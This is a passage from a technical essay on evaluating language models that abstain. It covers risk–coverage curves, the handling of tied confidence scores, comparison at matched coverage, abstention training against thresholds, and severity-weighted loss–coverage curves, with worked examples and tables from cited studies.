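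Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, tested 20 language models and found a far worse case in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 524 test items, then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. The two choices together gave a four-level confidence score. For most of the models, accuracy improved as coverage fell. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 92.7% at full coverage to 98.7% at 30% coverage. Gemini's curve was flat. It kept 97% of its answers, and those were no more accurate than the few it withdrew.

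DeepSeek-R1's risk was 15% with no abstention, 45% at 30% coverage and 89% at 10% coverage. It kept only 18% of its answers, and three-quarters of those were wrong, while 98.6% of the answers it withdrew were right. The score therefore separated right answers from wrong ones well, but it ranked the wrong ones higher. Accepting only the withdrawn answers would have given 82% coverage and 1.4% risk. I would want to see the same reversal on new questions before relying on it, since R1 may simply have misread the instruction.

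A curve can also fall and then rise again. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) tested scores for individual claims in long texts written by gpt-oss-120b. With P(True), risk fell at first as the threshold became stricter, but further tightening soon raised it most of the way back to its starting level while also reducing coverage.

When the curves of two systems cross, the better system depends on the coverage that the user needs. Cacioli's results include such a pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash:

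| Coverage | Sonnet 4.6: risk | Gemini 3 Flash: risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| 70% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 5.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash is the better choice if every question must be answered, and Sonnet 4.6 is better if a fifth of them can be sent elsewhere. Sonnet 4.6 gained much more from withholding its least confident fifth of answers because about 23% of them were wrong, compared with about 7% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

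Curves can also cross when they use different scores for the same answers. Lee added a count of related training examples to the score for two of the database models. Risk at 85% coverage fell by 0.13 and 0.22 percentage points, while risk at 50% coverage rose by 0.04 and 0.07 points. These differences are tiny, but they show that an improvement at one coverage may not hold at another.

### Rescaling the scores

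Like the threshold rule, the curve depends only on the order of the scores. Any change that keeps that order, such as halving or squaring every positive score, leaves the curve unchanged.

For this reason, the curve doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.80 are right 80% of the time. If B's ten scores run from 0.99 down to 0.90, they average 0.945. B gets only 70% of its answers right, so it would be badly overconfident. Subtracting 0.245 from every score lowers the average to 0.70 and changes nothing in the table above. Conversely, a score of 0.70 for every answer would be perfectly calibrated on these questions but would give a flat curve.

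Developers often recalibrate a model in the hope that it will abstain better. Rabanser and Papernot found that the usual methods barely improve the curve, because they rescale the confidence scores but rarely reorder them. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, can be an exception. It keeps answers in the same confidence order when there are two classes, but with three or more, the top probability depends on all of the class scores, so two answers can swap places and the curve can move slightly.

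Reordering changes the curve but doesn't always improve it. Gogulapati compared scores for an image classifier by AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer is rated less confident than a random correct one. A score that combined the top class probability with the entropy of the class probabilities had an AUROC of 0.923. Adding a third signal, based on how far an image was from typical examples of its class, lowered the AUROC to 0.881.

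### Tied scores

The formula for R(k) in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) assumes that no two answers have the same score. Language models that state their confidence in words or numbers routinely break this assumption. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence when labelling film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The model used only eight different values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) reports between 1 and 13 usable score levels across 25 model–dataset pairs.

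When many answers share the same confidence score, a threshold accepts or withholds them all together, so a system can reach only a few coverages. Withholding 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers left 97.9% of the rest correct. Getting above 98% required withholding 39.7%, because no threshold gave a coverage in between. Sun and colleagues point out that recalibration can't fix this, since a rescaled score has no more distinct values than the original.

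To compare such a system with others at a coverage inside a tied block, the evaluator can assume that it picks among the tied answers at random. Suppose that b answers rank above the block, E of them wrong, and that the block has m answers, e of them wrong. If the system accepts j answers from the block, its expected risk is

(E + j × e/m) / (b + j).

Lee and Gogulapati both handle ties this way. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, tested an extreme case of ties, a yes/no flag that puts every answer in one of two tied blocks. Random picking is also a rule a real system could follow. Franc and colleagues prove that a system that must reach an exact coverage can do no better than accept answers at random when they are tied at the threshold, provided the score reflects each answer's true chance of being wrong.

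Now suppose System A rounds its scores, so that its first six answers are all "high" and its last four are all "low". The high block has two errors and the low block has three. At 80% coverage, A accepts the whole high block and two low answers chosen at random, so its expected risk is (2 + 2 × 3/4) / 8, or 44%. The table compares this calculation with the common mistake of listing the correct answers first within each block.

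| Coverage | A, original scores | A, rounded, ties at random | A, rounded, correct answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 30% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| 60% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 70% | 43% | 39% | 29% |
| 80% | 38% | 44% | 38% |
| 90% | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Although rounding only discards information, the last column is never higher than the first and is often much lower. Up to 50% coverage, it equals System B's curve. The mistake lowers the curve more when the score is coarser. If all ten answers had the same score, listing the correct ones first would produce the perfect-ordering curve, even though the score carries no information.

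The mistake is easy to make. A program that sorts pairs of a score and an error mark may use the mark to break ties, or a data file may list correct answers first. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes two related faults in existing code. One program treated each tied answer as a separate step, so the order of the data affected the curve. Another let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage the system could reach, which favored systems that could not reach low coverages.

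Drawing straight lines between the reachable points causes a similar problem. System A with rounded scores has a risk of 33% at 60% coverage, its lowest coverage above zero. A line from there to zero risk at zero coverage would put its risk at 30% coverage at 17%, half the correct figure. When Merdjanovska and colleagues ranked five confidence scores by the area under the curve, agreement among four sampled answers came first with straight lines but last with steps, which count a higher accuracy only once the system can reach it. Steps suit a system that must treat tied answers alike, while the formula for random picking suits one that may choose among them at random.

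Cacioli's curves call for some caution for the same reason. There are only four confidence levels, so many of the plotted coverages fall inside a block of tied items, and the order of the items in the file may have affected the exact figures. The accuracy of one small model, Gemma 3 1B, rose from 60% to 81% at 10% coverage even though its score sorted the answers slightly worse than chance.

### Cross-model disagreement against entropy

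In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured curves for two scores that rarely produce ties. The first is the entropy of the answering model's token probabilities, which is low when most of the probability falls on a few tokens. The second is cross-model perplexity, which is high when a second model, given the question and the answer, assigns low probability to the answer's tokens. Cross-model perplexity could catch confident errors, which the answering model's entropy misses.

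Gorbett and Jana tested 15 pairs of an answering model and a checking model, drawn from seven small models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They plot accuracy instead of risk, so a higher curve is better. Averaged over the pairs, the curve for cross-model perplexity was higher at almost every coverage on both tests.

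| Test | Accuracy with no abstention | Area, own entropy | Area, cross-model perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43% | 53.1 | 60.4 |
| GSM8K | 36% | 40.3 | 42.5 |

The area under each curve is roughly its accuracy averaged over all coverages. The first column is the average accuracy of the 15 answering models, calculated from the results for each pair. A random score would have about the same area. On MMLU, entropy gains about 10 points over random withholding and cross-model perplexity gains about 17. On GSM8K, the gains are only about 5 and 7 points, so neither score finds many of the errors in worked math solutions.

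The clearest example is Qwen-0.5B on MMLU, with the larger Qwen-7B as the checker. Qwen-0.5B gets 42% of the questions right, so a perfect confidence score would give zero risk up to 42% coverage. At 20% coverage, cross-model perplexity gave nearly perfect accuracy, while entropy stayed closer to the 42% the model gets without abstaining. But Qwen-7B gets 72% right by itself. MMLU answers are a single letter, so an operator already running Qwen-7B as a checker could use its answer instead, with little extra computation, and have 28% risk at full coverage. The curves compare only two scores for Qwen-0.5B's answers, so they don't show this option.

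The method can work even when the two models are about equally good. OLMo-7B gets 56% right on MMLU and Llama-3-8B gets 62%. OLMo-7B's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.503, which is about chance, while cross-model perplexity with Llama-3-8B as the checker reached 0.822. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models from different families make different confident errors.

The averaged curves also hide some pairs in which entropy did better than cross-model perplexity. Entropy had the higher AUROC in 3 of the 15 MMLU pairs. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, trivia questions given here with a passage to read, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than random. Mistral-7B's own entropy scored 0.85.

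## Computing risk at matched coverage

An evaluator who has full risk–coverage curves for two systems can read both at the same coverage and compare the risks. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the coverages before looking at the results, for instance 50%, 80% and 100%.
2. Multiply each coverage by the number of questions to get k, the number of answers each system will give.
3. Take each system's k most confident answers, picking at random among answers tied at the cutoff.
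4. Count the errors among those answers and divide by k.

Both systems must be given the same questions, but matching their coverage usually requires different thresholds, because scores from different systems don't share a scale. For example, one system may answer half the questions at a threshold of 0.95 and another at 0.60.

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, compares six models at 50% coverage. It also gives each model's risk after withholding half the answers at random, which is about the same as its error rate with no abstention.

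| Model | Risk, random half | Risk, most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Gemma-2-9B makes fewer errors than Qwen2.5-7B overall, but the two tie at 50% coverage because Qwen2.5-7B's confidence score identifies more of its errors. OLMo-2-7B gains the least from abstaining, although it has more errors to remove than four of the other models.

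### A curve against a single point

When one system has only one operating point, the evaluator adjusts the other system to match its coverage. If the fixed system gives C correct answers and W wrong ones, its risk is W / (C + W). The evaluator compares this with the risk of the adjustable system's C + W most confident answers. Zhang and colleagues use this method for models trained to abstain.

They kept only the questions on which every system gave a valid answer, because an invalid answer has no meaningful confidence score. Invalid answers included those in the wrong format and those that repeated themselves endlessly. Most came from models without the extra training, so counting them as errors would have made the trained models look better.

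Occasionally two systems answer the same share of questions without any adjustment. Shao (2026), in *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested rules for deciding which medical claims a system should state. Judging by the published percentages, two of the rules each released 306 of 319 test claims, a coverage of 96%. One used generic thresholds and released 15 claims labeled unusable (4.9%), while the other also considered the type of question and released 8 (2.6%). This is weak evidence for the second rule, because the difference is only seven claims and a human audit agreed with the automatically built labels in just 73 of 100 cases.

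In 2010, Ferrucci and colleagues on IBM's Watson team plotted the precision of their machines as curves and added a point for the winner of each of nearly 2,000 past *Jeopardy!* games. Each winner had a point rather than a curve because a person has only one answer rate in a finished game. Winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right.

The team's starting point, an older IBM system called PIQUANT, fell far short of that. It got 47% right on the 5% of clues where it was most confident and 13% right overall. At 45% coverage, it could have been right at most 13 / 45, or 29%, of the time, even with a perfect confidence score. The human points probably understate what winners could do, because they also depend on buzzer speed, which the machines' curves don't include, but the gap is too large for this to change the result.

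### Coverage at a fixed risk

Systems can also be compared by fixing the risk and measuring how many questions each one can answer. This suits an operator with a limit on errors. If the limit is on staff, as in a clinic that can review only a fifth of its cases by hand, comparing risk at a fixed coverage is more suitable.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) defines coverage at a given risk as the largest coverage at which the observed risk is within the limit, or zero if the risk is never within it. Using the largest coverage matters because risk can rise above the limit and then fall back as coverage increases. In the ten-question example, System A has a risk of 33% at 30% coverage and 25% at 40% coverage. With a limit of 25%, its coverage is 40%, but a search that stopped at the first breach would give 20%. System B reaches 80% coverage under the same limit.

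A strict risk limit can make very different systems look equal. The same paper reports results for the model gpt-6-luna on XNLI, a set of sentence pairs in 15 languages. No language's curve fell to 5% risk, so coverage at 5% risk was zero for all 15. At 50% coverage, however, risk was 8% in English and as high as 29% in Urdu.

On MASSIVE, a multilingual set of requests to voice assistants, coverage at 5% risk was 14 percentage points higher for English than for the average language, but risk at 50% coverage was only 2 points lower. Reporting both figures avoids the impression that the gap is simply large or small.

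The limit can also be another system's risk. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured the share of questions in African languages that a model can answer without exceeding its risk when it answers every English question. The average across seven models was 7.6%. A perfect confidence score would have raised it to 50.8%, so lower accuracy explains about half of the shortfall from 100% and poor ranking explains the rest. A system with accuracy A can cover at most A / (1 − r) of the questions at risk r. For example, a system that gets 40% of all questions right can answer at most half of them at 20% risk.

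Coverage at a fixed risk tends to be optimistic when the evaluator sets the threshold on the same answers that are then scored. The definition picks the largest coverage at which the observed risk is low enough, and the risk at that point may be low by chance. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) measured the effect at a risk limit of 5%. One model, Kev-9B, had 12% coverage with a threshold chosen on the test data and 2% with a threshold chosen on separate data. Using separate data raised the coverage of another model, Jev 1.13.0, from 13% to 17%, but its risk was then 5.8%, above the limit. Choosing k in advance avoids this problem because the evaluator doesn't search the curve. Methods with a guaranteed threshold, like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, avoid it by allowing for chance error in the observed risk.

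### Training to abstain against setting a threshold

Zhang and colleagues used matched coverage to test whether training a model to abstain works better than putting a threshold on its answers. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model answered factual questions from memory on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, which had between 3,610 and 11,313 test questions each.

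They trained each model to abstain in three ways:

- R-Tuning teaches the model to follow its answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether it originally got that training question right. An unsure answer counts as an abstention.
- TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. The reward for abstaining was −0.5, 0 or +0.5 in separate runs.
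- UCPO also uses reinforcement learning, but adjusts the value of abstaining as training goes on.

The thresholded systems started from the same models. Some used the starting model unchanged, with either semantic entropy or a probe as the confidence score. Others used a model first trained for accuracy alone, on the same questions as the abstention methods, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Zhang and colleagues call this combination TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select".

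Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 72.7% of the TriviaQA questions after TruthRL training with an abstention reward of 0. The table compares the systems at that coverage.

| System at 72.7% coverage | Risk |
|---|---|
| TruthRL | 16.2% |
| Starting model, semantic entropy | 22.1% |
| Starting model, probe | 23.2% |
| Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | 17.7% |
| Accuracy-trained model, probe | 17.6% |

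TruthRL has the lowest risk here, but accuracy training closes about three-quarters of the gap between the starting model with semantic entropy and TruthRL. The next table shows the average risk over all nine pairs of model and question set. In each row, every system has the same coverage as the abstention-trained model.

| Abstention-trained model | Its own risk | Starting model, entropy | Starting model, probe | Accuracy-trained, entropy | Accuracy-trained, probe |
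|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. The last column averages the same systems in every row, but their average risk ranges from 20.9% to 26.0% because the coverage changes.

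R-Tuning and UCPO both have a higher average risk than the starting models with either a probe or semantic entropy, even though the probe only has to be fitted and semantic entropy requires no training. TruthRL does much better than either, but the accuracy-trained models with a probe beat it in 17 of 27 comparisons and have an average risk 1.5 points lower.

That lead is less solid than the count suggests. The accuracy-trained version wins all nine comparisons on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, by an average of 5 points. On the other two models it wins only 8 of 18, and its average risk is 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The three TruthRL runs also ended up at similar coverages in nearly every pairing, so the 27 comparisons are closer to nine independent ones. The results are evidence that a threshold can roughly match TruthRL while leaving the answer rate adjustable, but they don't show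 that using a threshold is generally better.

Grading errors probably don't explain the results. The grader was another language model, gpt-oss-20b, and it agreed with human graders on 91% of 300 sampled outputs. It gave no credit for 25 correct answers and undeserved credit for one output, so the true risks for all the systems are probably somewhat lower than the table shows.

An adjustable system can also help compare two fixed systems that have different coverage. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, UCPO had a risk of 7.4% at 74% coverage, and TruthRL with a reward of 0 had a risk of 10.8% at 90% coverage. The accuracy-trained model with a probe, which is adjustable, had a risk of 6.0% at UCPO's coverage and 10.8% at TruthRL's. UCPO therefore did worse than the adjustable system at the same coverage, while TruthRL matched it. This suggests that UCPO had a lower risk than TruthRL because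 it answered fewer questions.

### Answering better or withholding better

A system can have a lower risk at a given coverage because it answers better or because it is better at choosing which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate these two effects by comparing each system with the starting model, question by question.

In the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct example, the starting model gets 398 of every 1,000 TriviaQA questions wrong if it answers them all. TruthRL training corrects some errors and introduces others, for a net reduction of about 45. At 72.7% coverage, the trained model answers 727 questions and declines 273, of which the starting model had got 235 wrong. That leaves about 398 − 45 − 235 = 118 errors among the 727 answers, or 16%.

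The table gives the same calculation for three confidence scores applied to the starting model, using counts worked out from the published percentages.

| System | Errors at the start | Net errors corrected | Errors withheld | Errors left | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 398 | 45 | 235 | 118 | 16% |
| Semantic entropy | 398 | 0 | 237 | 161 | 22% |
| P(True) | 398 | 0 | 206 | 192 | 26% |
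| Token probabilities | 398 | 0 | 119 | 279 | 38% |

A threshold doesn't change the answers, so it corrects no errors. Thresholding on semantic entropy withholds slightly more errors than TruthRL does, so TruthRL's lower risk comes entirely from better answers. Thresholding on token probabilities is barely better than withholding 273 answers at random, which would remove about 109 errors and leave a risk of 40%.

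The general formula follows from the same subtraction. With N questions and coverage c,

errors left = errors at the start − net errors corrected − errors withheld.

Dividing everything by cN, the number of answers given, turns the left side into the risk:

r(c) = r₀ / c − G_ans − ((1 − c) / c) × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the starting model's risk with no abstention. G_ans, which Zhang and colleagues call answering ability, is the net number of errors corrected divided by the number of answers given. G_dis, or distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong. The factor (1 − c) / c appears because G_dis is a share of the (1 − c)N withheld questions, while risk is a share of the cN answers. For TruthRL in the example,

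0.398 / 0.727 − 0.061 − (0.273 / 0.727) × 0.862 = 0.162.

Systems that start from the same model and have the same coverage share r₀ and c, so any difference in their risks must come from G_ans or G_dis. Averaged over the nine pairings, G_dis was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy. TruthRL's G_ans was positive in every pairing and averaged 5.1%. The advantage of this abstention training over a good confidence score was therefore that the model learned to answer better. Zhang and colleagues note that Feng and colleagues saw something similar in classifiers in 2023.

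This is why the researchers tried training for accuracy alone. It raised accuracy in every pairing, by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points, and lowered risk at matched coverage in 81 of 90 comparisons with the starting models. It also made some confidence scores worse at ranking answers, especially for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe's ranking declined less because they fitted a new probe to each trained model.

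G_dis can be high simply because most of the model's answers are wrong. On PopQA at 20% coverage, 79% of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers withheld using token probabilities were wrong. But the published figures imply that the model got about 80% of all the questions wrong, so withholding answers at random would have done just as well.

G_dis also scores the trained model's abstentions using the starting model's mistakes. If the starting model got a question wrong, and TruthRL training taught the model the right answer but it abstained anyway, the formula counts the abstention as an error avoided. G_dis can't measure how well the trained model recognizes its own errors, because that model's withheld answers are unknown.

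### Systems that can't reach the coverage

An abstention-trained model gives no answer to the questions it declines, so an evaluator can lower its coverage but not raise it. Zhang and colleagues lowered the coverage of TruthRL-trained Qwen3-8B using a probe fitted to the questions it answered. This produced a partial curve that stopped at the model's natural answer rate. On TriviaQA, the curve largely overlapped that of the accuracy-trained model. On the other two question sets, the TruthRL model matched or beat the accuracy-trained model at lower coverages but did worse near the upper end of the shared range.

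Retraining a model with a different reward for abstaining does little to fill in the missing part of its risk–coverage curve. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with TruthRL answered nearly everything when abstaining earned −1, the same as an error. Coverage dropped abruptly when the reward for abstaining was raised to −0.9, but raising it further to −0.75, −0.5 and 0 changed coverage little and in no consistent direction.

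Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, hit a lower ceiling. The paper adapts a method that scholars of hadith, reports about the Prophet Muhammad, used to judge a report by the people who passed it on. Raja's software grades each source and program that handled a claim, then decides whether to release the claim. Raja tested it on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, after corrupting some of them, and counted an error each time the software released a corrupted claim.

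Raja planned to compare the software against a confidence threshold at 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% coverage, but the software's coverage never exceeded 4.8%. A component that checks each claim's content returned "unverifiable" for most claims, which sent them to human review. The software released no corrupted claims, while the threshold's risk was 15% to 16% at the planned coverages. Raja reported the comparison as inconclusive because the two systems never answered the same share of claims.

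The two systems could still have been matched at 4.8%, the software's coverage, by adjusting the other system's threshold. The other system's risk would probably still have been around 16%, because its confidence score had almost no relation to which claims were corrupted. Raja's software would have had the lower risk, but only compared with a system that was in effect withholding claims at random. A matched comparison should be planned to include at least one coverage that every system is likely to reach.

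### Models without a confidence score

Some chatbots return only an answer or "I don't know", without a confidence score. An evaluator can often estimate a score by repeated sampling, but this means running each question many times. Kalai and colleagues instead propose an "open rubric", in which the prompt states how the test scores errors and abstentions so that the model can adjust how often it answers.

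Four leading models were told that abstaining would earn 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer. These rewards are equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points per error. With one exception, the models abstained more as the percentage rose. They also scored better when the prompt stated the scoring rule. With a 1-point penalty, stating the rule raised Grok 4's net score on SimpleQA from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

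Each stated penalty gives one operating point, so several penalties give a rough curve. Two models told the same penalty may still answer different shares of the questions, so the evaluator has to estimate risk at a coverage between the measured points. One way is to randomly assign each question one of two penalties. Suppose a model answers 80 of every 100 questions under a mild penalty and gets 24 wrong, and answers 50 under a harsher one and gets 8 wrong. Using each penalty for half the questions would give about 65 answers with 16 errors, a risk of 25%. Averaging the two risks, 30% and 16%, would wrongly give 23%.

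Other researchers have had less success with stated penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarizes several attempts:

- In RiskEval, by Wang and colleagues, the share of abstentions hardly changed with the penalty. Scores improved when the researchers asked for each model's confidence and applied the threshold themselves.
- In I-CALM, by Zong and colleagues, models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors.
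- Wu and colleagues put the required confidence in the prompt during reinforcement learning, and the trained model's decisions still didn't depend on it.

The I-CALM result might help explain why Kalai and colleagues saw a clear response, since their prompts mentioned a reward for abstaining. But they also ran a small test with prompts that stated a penalty, and the results seemed similar.

Penalties can be much larger. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with prompts in which a correct answer earned 1 point and an error could lose as many as 100. At that penalty, a model should answer only if its answer is more than 99% likely to be correct. The paper also trained models to abstain. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it, but models each trained for one penalty did better than an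 external threshold when the penalty was high. This result favors abstention training more than Zhang and colleagues' results do, although training for a single penalty gives up the adjustable answer rate.

An open rubric tests both how well a model follows the scoring rule and how well it predicts its own errors. If coverage barely changes, the evaluator has only a cluster of nearby points and is again comparing a curve with, in effect, a single point.

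### Users receive the system as shipped

One objection to matched coverage is that most users can't adjust a chatbot's answer rate. They get the rate its developer chose, so a comparison at another rate may describe a product that nobody uses. Kalai and colleagues concede a similar problem with open rubrics, which state the scoring in the prompt. Users rarely say how confident an answer should be, so prompts without the scoring are closer to ordinary use.

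The objection is right about one kind of decision. Somebody choosing between two fixed products should compare them as they are, including a poor choice of answer rate. But this still requires a view on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores a correct answer as 1 − τ, an error as −τ and an abstention as 0, where τ is the confidence that the user requires. The average score per question is then

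coverage × (1 − risk − τ).

Suppose one product has 40% coverage and 10% risk, and another has 80% coverage and 18% risk. A user who requires 50% confidence should prefer the second, which scores 0.26 to the first's 0.16. A user who requires 80% confidence should prefer the first, which scores 0.04 to the second's 0.016.

Comparing systems at matched coverage shows whether one gives better answers or is better at choosing when to withhold them. Developers need to know this when choosing a training method, as do companies that build on a model and can add their own threshold.

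For some pairs of products, the distinction hardly matters. Fischer and colleagues tested the model Qwen3.8 on the questions about biology papers, with and without their search harness. Alone, it had 96.0% coverage and a risk of 59.7%. With the harness, it had 92.5% coverage and a risk of 5.4%. Even if the model alone dropped its worst answers to reach 92.5% coverage, its risk would still be at least 58%.

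### Equal coverage on different questions

Two systems that each answer 60 of 100 questions may not answer the same 60. For example, they might have 40 answered questions in common.

| Questions | System P: wrong ÷ answered | System Q: wrong ÷ answered |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by both | 4 ÷ 40 (10%) | 6 ÷ 40 (15%) |
| Answered by only one | 8 ÷ 20 (40%) | 2 ÷ 20 (10%) |
| Total | 12 ÷ 60 (20%) | 8 ÷ 60 (13%) |

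Q has the lower risk at matched coverage, but P does better on the questions that both answered. P's higher risk comes from the other 20 questions it answered, which may be harder. Q is still the better choice for a user who will receive the systems' answers unchanged, because that user's risk depends partly on which questions the system answers. P may be the better starting point for a developer who plans to replace the confidence score.

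Evaluators should therefore report both comparisons, but the shared questions can't replace the full set. They are probably easier than average, because both systems were confident enough to answer them, and they leave out every question that only one system answered. If the evaluator can get an answer to every question from both systems, the error rates at full coverage are a cleaner test of answer quality.

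Models with the same overall coverage can also differ in how much of each topic they cover. *Safety-Flag* combines several benchmarks, and a model can reach 50% coverage by declining most of a difficult one. When the evaluators required 50% coverage within each benchmark, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B were no longer tied. Gemma-2-9B's average risk was 7.4% and Qwen2.5-7B's was 9.7%.

### Choosing the coverage after seeing the results

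When two curves cross, which system looks better depends on the coverage chosen for the comparison. Two simple baselines in the Watson project show how easily the ranking could change. A system based on text search was more accurate when both answered every clue, but its curve was nearly flat. A system that looked up answers in a database had a much more informative confidence score, and its precision fell quickly as it answered more clues. Text search would therefore look better at 100% coverage, and the database system would presumably look better at low coverage.

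Fixing the coverages in advance removes most of this freedom, provided that readers can check when they were fixed. Raja wrote an analysis plan before running the experiment but published it with the first results, and acknowledges that the public record therefore doesn't prove when the plan was written. Plotting the whole curve is a simpler safeguard because it shows readers whether the systems' ranking depends on the coverage.

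When one system is fixed, the evaluator has to compare the other at the fixed system's coverage, but can still choose which comparisons to show. For example, the TriviaQA row at 72.7% coverage, taken alone, makes TruthRL look better than the accuracy-trained model with a probe, while any of the Qwen3-8B rows would make it look worse.

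## Weighting errors by severity: the loss–coverage curve

Two systems can have the same risk at the same coverage and still do very different amounts of harm. Suppose two medical chatbots each answer 80 of 100 questions and get 4 of them wrong. One misspells four drug names, and the other recommends four overdoses. Both have 80% coverage and 5% risk, so the matched comparison that Zhang and colleagues use would not distinguish between them. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how severe language models' errors are, found that Ministral-14B and another model had almost exactly the same error rate, about 59%, but severe errors were relatively more common in one than in the other.

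An evaluator can account for differences in severity by giving each error a weight, with 1 for a minor error, and adding up the weights instead of counting the errors. Plotting the total against coverage gives a loss–coverage curve.

### Three denominators

Sort and mark the answers as for the risk–coverage curve, with eₖ equal to 1 for an error, and let wₖ be the severity weight of the k-th answer. The total loss over the first k answers is

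D(k) = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ.

Correct answers add nothing. The total can be divided by three different things, and each gives a different curve.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per answer | D(k) / k | average harm from an answer that a user receives |
| Loss per question | D(k) / N | average harm per question asked, answered or not |
| Weighted error rate | D(k) / (w₁ + … + wₖ) | share of the answered questions' total weight that the system got wrong |

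If every weight is 1, the first and third formulas give the risk and the second gives the wrong-answer rate. Estienne and colleagues use the first formula, defining selective risk as the average cost of the accepted answers.

Loss per question is coverage times loss per answer, so the two measures always rank systems in the same order at matched coverage. Loss per question never falls as coverage rises, which makes it easy to see the coverage levels at which harm increases.

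*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) divides by all cases in this way. It tests how AI voice systems handle calls, and scales the weights so that an unsafe outcome counts as 1 on a life-safety call and 0.5 on a fraud call. One system, Grok Voice, scored 18.7 per 100 calls. That score could come from about 19 life-safety failures, about 37 fraud failures or some mixture.

The weighted error rate always lies between 0 and 1. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, use it under the name "normalized excess cost". It requires a weight for every answered question, including the ones the system got right, and it can rank systems differently from the other two curves. Suppose that two systems each give ten answers:

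- The first answers ten questions of weight 1 and gets two wrong. Its loss per answer is 0.2 and its weighted error rate is 2/10, or 20%.
- The second answers five questions of weight 1 and five of weight 10, and gets one of the heavy ones wrong. Its loss per answer is 1.0 and its weighted error rate is 10/55, or 18%.

The second system causes five times as much harm per answer, but its weighted error rate is slightly lower because it also answered four heavily weighted questions correctly. Loss per answer is probably the better measure for an operator whose staff would handle the withheld questions well. The weighted error rate is more useful for judging how well a system did on the questions it answered.

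### The ten-question example with one severe error

Suppose that in the earlier example of Systems A and B, one of the ten questions has a weight of 10 and the other nine have a weight of 1. B gets the heavy question wrong, and that answer is its fifth most confident and its first error. A gets the heavy question right with its fourth most confident answer, so all five of A's errors have a weight of 1.

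| Coverage | A: loss per answer | B: loss per answer | A: loss per question | B: loss per question | A: weighted error rate | B: weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 14% | 71% |
| 60% | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 13% | 67% |
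| 70% | 0.43 | 1.43 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 19% | 63% |
| 80% | 0.38 | 1.38 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 18% | 65% |
| 90% | 0.44 | 1.33 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 22% | 67% |
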